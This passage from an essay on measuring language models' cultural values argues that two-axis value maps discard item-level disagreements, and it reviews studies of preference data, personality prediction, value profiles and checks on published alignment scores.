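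When the researchers trained Qwen to care less about power, preference optimization produced a change of up to 0.125, with taxes between 0.12 and 0.16. Supervised fine-tuning produced a change of at most 0.03, with taxes between 0.10 and 0.13. The researchers describe the two methods as reaching similar gains with different taxes, but in their figures the largest change from preference optimization is about four times the largest from fine-tuning.

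Chen and Shen find more evidence that the changes follow a pattern. Changes in conformity, tradition and security were often among those most closely tied to changes in other values, and the strongly affected values tended to be neighbors on Schwartz's circle. They treat all such joint movement as a drawback because it makes the intervention less precise. But some of it is desirable if a developer wants a model to resemble people. People who care more about security tend to care more about conformity too, so a model that changed only its answers about security would become less like them.

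A correlation also doesn't show how far the other values moved. If conformity rose by the same amount in every situation, the change wouldn't correlate with anything, even though the model had become more conformist. Chen and Shen's second measure, the average change in each non-target value divided by the change in the target value, would detect this. Researchers would need that measure for individual survey items to predict how training toward a map point changes the residual.

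### Using the axes to write the options

A value map can also help train a model without serving as the target. Developers commonly collect preference data by showing people several replies to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. If all the replies express similar values, developers learn little about people with other values. Someone who wants a traditional answer to a question about marriage can't choose one if every reply is secular.

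For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 language models. They varied the candidate replies along the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, so that people could choose, for instance, between a more traditional reply and a more secular one. They also showed that ordinary sampling from a model produces replies too similar to teach another model about these differences in preference, even along the two axes.

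To solve this, the researchers prompted a model to write a set of deliberately different replies. Alignment methods learned people's varying preferences much better from such sets. The researchers then used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from people in the five countries.

Here the map influences which replies people see, but people choose between complete texts. Someone who is religious and relaxed about abortion can reject a reply that reflects only one of these views, even if its position on the map matches theirs exactly. The choices can therefore contain information about the residual, and a model trained on them could learn it. Two axes still can't guarantee that the replies vary in everything that matters to people. If no reply combines religious faith with tolerance of abortion, nobody can choose that combination.

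## Testing whether the discarded answers matter

A model that has reached its target point can still disagree with the population on many individual questions. Nobody can correct all of these disagreements, and some are harmless, so a developer needs to know which ones matter.

### What counts as mattering

Suppose a model and a country have the same position on the map, but the model's answers are less religious than those of the country's people and stricter about abortion. The disagreement matters if it changes the model's behavior, such as the advice it gives a user who asks about ending a pregnancy. It also matters if it predicts answers to questions left off the map, such as those on divorce or euthanasia, or if it affects how the model treats some group, for example by giving young women replies that fit their views much worse than its replies to older men fit theirs.

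Variance explained can't settle any of this, because researchers calculate it only from the items that went into the axes.

### Single items against broad scores

Personality researchers also reduce questionnaires to a few broad scores, and they have tested what information this loses. In *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, Seeboth and Mõttus (2018) used data on 8,719 British adults who had answered 50 questions at about age 50, ten on each of five broad traits: conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. They predicted 40 outcomes, most of them recorded about five years later, first from the five trait scores and then from the 50 separate answers. They fitted each formula on three quarters of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

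On average, the 50 answers explained 5.45 percent of the variance in the outcomes, and the five traits explained 4.18 percent. The separate answers predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes better than the traits did. The gap was large for educational qualifications (21.2 versus 13.6 percent) and small for getting enough sleep (15.8 versus 14.5 percent). Seeboth and Mõttus had expected broad traits to do relatively better with broad outcomes such as income, but the breadth of the outcome made no difference.

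Since a formula with 50 predictors can pick up chance patterns, they also simulated data in which the five traits produced the outcomes. The trait scores predicted better in 83 percent of these cases, but with a sample this large, the items still achieved 96 percent of the traits' accuracy on average. In the real data, using the traits instead of the items lost 23 percent of the predictive power.

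Seeboth and Mõttus also removed from each item whatever the trait scores could predict, and the leftovers still explained 5.11 percent of the variance. This figure doesn't isolate what the items predict beyond the traits, because the leftovers still contain the traits. To avoid using an item to predict itself, the researchers left it out of its own trait score. If a trait has only two standardized items, x and y, that correlate at .5, the leftovers are x − 0.5y and y − 0.5x. Their sum is 0.5(x + y), half the trait score, so a regression can rebuild the trait from them. The orthogonal projection residual defined earlier for map distance doesn't have this problem.

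The evidence from value research is less direct. In the immigration study described earlier, only one of two kinds of security predicted people's attitudes. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) set out to compare seven value models as predictors of behavior and mental health among 271 students. Such a comparison can show which questionnaire predicts best, but not whether a questionnaire's individual items predict better than its summary scores.

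Broad scores are more reliable than narrow ones. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* reports reliabilities between .60 and .74 for scales of two or three items, while *The psychology of romantic relationships* reports reliabilities between .84 and .88 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups. The correlation a scale shows with a behavior is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. A true correlation of .30 therefore appears as about .23 on a scale with a reliability of .60, and as about .28 on one with a reliability of .86. At these reliabilities, a narrow value's true correlation with the behavior has to be about 20 percent higher than a broad value's before the narrow value predicts better.

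Finer scales aren't always much less reliable. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* scored the same 57 items as ten values and as 19. Reliabilities ranged from .63 to .83 for the ten values and from .61 to .82 for the 19.

The number of cases also matters. Seeboth and Mõttus fitted their formulas on up to about 6,500 people, which offsets much of the noise in single answers. Broad scores are easier to defend when predicting national outcomes from value surveys, because there are only about 100 countries to use.

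### Five factors made for language models

The Inglehart-Welzel axes and Schwartz's values describe how people differ, and language models may differ from one another in other ways. Ye and colleagues therefore derived a value system from what models write. They used language models to name the values behind a large collection of model replies, and cut 1,183 names to 123 by removing near-duplicates. They paired 33 models with 21 prompts to get 693 test subjects. They asked each subject 123 questions that called for advice, and had a language model score the replies on all 123 values. Principal component analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

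They compared these factors with two versions of Schwartz's system:

| | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | .56 | .23 | .68 |
| RMSEA, another measure of fit (lower is better) | .10 | .11 | .12 |
| Correct predictions of which of two models is safer | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after training toward targets in the system | – | −1.40 | −1.26 |
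| Helpfulness after the same training | – | 2.13 | 2.16 |

The five factors have the best result in every row except the second, where they have the worst. Their comparative fit index is still far below the usual minimum of .90. The comparison also favored them, because Ye and colleagues built the factors from half of the same data and dropped values that didn't fit clearly. For Schwartz's system, a program assigned each of the 123 values to the category closest in meaning. The five factors' advantage in predicting safety is smaller than the margins reported with it.

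The study is still useful for choosing axes. Rationality correlated below .5 with every one of Schwartz's ten values, so a map based on his system would partly miss one way these models differ. But different prompts might have produced different factors. Nineteen of the 21 prompts the researchers used to create the differences were versions of the Value Anchor described earlier, one for each of Schwartz's refined values.

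Ye and colleagues compared the five factors with other summaries but never with the full set of 123 values, so the results don't show that five scores are enough. The variance per component leveled off at the fifth or sixth component, and they kept five because those were reliable. The social responsibility factor alone combines more than 40 values, including diversity, tolerance and cultural preservation. A model that prioritizes cultural preservation could get the same score as one that prioritizes diversity.

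Researchers could test whether such differences matter by predicting the models' safety, or the advice they give, first from the five scores and then from all 123 values, and checking both sets of predictions on models they had set aside. The larger set might not do better, because extra scores can add more noise than information when there are few models to learn from. In the table, Schwartz's four broad groups predicted safety more accurately than his ten values, although the margins of error are wide.

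The answer may also depend on which outcome is measured. Models with higher self-competence scores tended to be less safe, but when Ye and colleagues derived training targets from human preferences, the target for self-competence was the highest possible score.

### From a profile to a reply

Some users may want replies that fit their own values, which requires a model to work out what their survey answers imply for a particular question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could do this when judging replies. Two were reward models, whose scores are used to train other models, and four were general language models.

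The researchers took 18 value profiles from World Values Survey respondents and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences, such as brief and warm. A full profile listed about 200 of the respondent's survey answers as sentences. The judge saw a profile, a user's question and two replies, and had to pick the reply this person would prefer. The benchmark contains 165,888 such comparisons.

The best judge was right just under 75 percent of the time with the full profile, while accuracy with only the relevant statements was above 99 percent. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from the relevant statements.

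The gap is a good reason not to give a model everything in a survey, but it isn't a reason to use axes, because the specific answers relevant to the question were what helped. One profile combined the statement that God is not important with traditional norms for children. For a question about religious belief, GPT-4.1-mini chose a reply that affirmed faith. When prompted to reason step by step, it instead chose one that acknowledged secular alternatives. The importance of God and the qualities to teach children belong to the same Inglehart-Welzel axis, so a coordinate would have combined two answers that the judge needed to keep separate.

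Ghate and colleagues did not test a profile with only a map position, although they had already sorted about 94,000 respondents into the four quarters of the map. Adding this condition would show directly how much compression affects the judges' performance. If they did as well with two coordinates as with the relevant answers, the discarded answers wouldn't matter for these conversations.

Even a complete set of value scores may not predict what people want in a particular situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Re³Culture*, a dataset for which more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. They also chose realistic dilemmas, ranked the values that should guide the answer, and wrote an answer.

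When people prioritized one value over another in a dilemma, their questionnaire scores ranked the two in the same order about 53 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Some of this failure may come from the language model that translated people's chosen values into Schwartz's ten. But priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but the order reversed, by about three to one, in questions about personal life choices. The study can't separate the effect of reducing 21 answers to ten scores from the effect of asking about values in the abstract.

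### When there are too few people

Yao and colleagues also give a good reason for using simpler representations. Ideally, they would estimate how often each combination of values occurs in a community. But if each of ten values can be absent, weak or strong in a reply, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With just over 700 people across four cultures, nearly every combination would appear in only one person's replies or in none.

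They use two simpler descriptions instead. One records how often each value is absent, weak or strong, considering each value separately, which takes 20 independent numbers for ten values. The other gives each value's average share of a person's priorities, which takes nine. The first description omits which values go together, and the second also omits how strongly people express their values overall.

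This reason for compressing is statistical and doesn't imply that the missing information is unimportant. Both descriptions also keep every value separate, so errors on tradition and security can't cancel each other, as they could on a two-axis map.

The argument is much weaker for country means. With 1,000 respondents and a standard deviation of 2.81 on the abortion question, the standard error of the mean is 0.09 points. A developer with such data can compare a model with the country on every item. The small number of respondents becomes an obstacle when the developer wants to know how answers combine or what small groups think.

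### Checking a published score

Suppose a developer reports that a model is only 0.2 units from a country on the map. The following checks start with the cheapest:

1. **Inspect the item residuals.** List the gap between the model and the country on each item, then compare the model's item distance with that of real countries that are equally close on the map. If those countries have item distances between 0.8 and 1.6 and the model's is 2.9, the score overstates the agreement. A large gap on a single item also deserves attention. In Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), *ValueCompass*, 112 people and five models rated whether an AI assistant should follow each of 56 values in various situations. People often endorsed national security, while the models largely rejected it. Schwartz's security value also includes family security and social order, so an average over these items could hide the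 disagreement.

2. **Predict held-out items.** Choose a subject that the map leaves out, such as gender roles, and use the countries' coordinates to predict their answers. Apply the same formula to the model, then ask it the questions. If the formula is usually within 0.25 points for countries it hasn't seen but misses the model by 0.8, the model's position doesn't imply what the same position implies for a country. Next, predict the countries' answers from all ten items instead of two coordinates. If this works clearly better on countries set aside for testing, the axes have discarded useful information. Leave out whole subjects, because a near-duplicate of an item on the map is too easy to predict.

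3. **Compare subgroups.** Calculate the item distance to each age group, sex, region and ethnic group, and to random groups of the same size from the same country. The score should lose credit if the model is farther from one group than from nearly all the random ones, or if steering moved it away from a group while the national average improved. In Yao and colleagues' data, differences between demographic groups within a culture were almost as large as those between cultures (0.306 versus 0.354 on Schwartz's values). Models that simulated these communities also tended to resemble adults under 45 more closely than older ones.

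4. **Test open-ended behavior.** Write ordinary requests on the subjects where the earlier checks found disagreement, and collect replies to several wordings, counting refusals. Include a second model with the same map position but different item answers. People from the country should then judge, without knowing which model wrote what, which position each reply takes. Asking which reply they prefer is less informative. When Yao and colleagues analyzed the reasons people gave for preferring a reply in conversations about values or controversial subjects, 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and only 11.4 percent mentioned agreement with their values. The replies should also be similar in style, because the judges in *EVALUESTEER* tended to favor a matching style over matching values. If the two models give recognizably different advice, the discarded answers matter and the shared position is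 misleading. If a model's advice contradicts its own survey answers, neither its map distance nor its item distance is a good guide to its behavior. If people can't tell the two models' positions apart, the disagreement is harmless for those requests.
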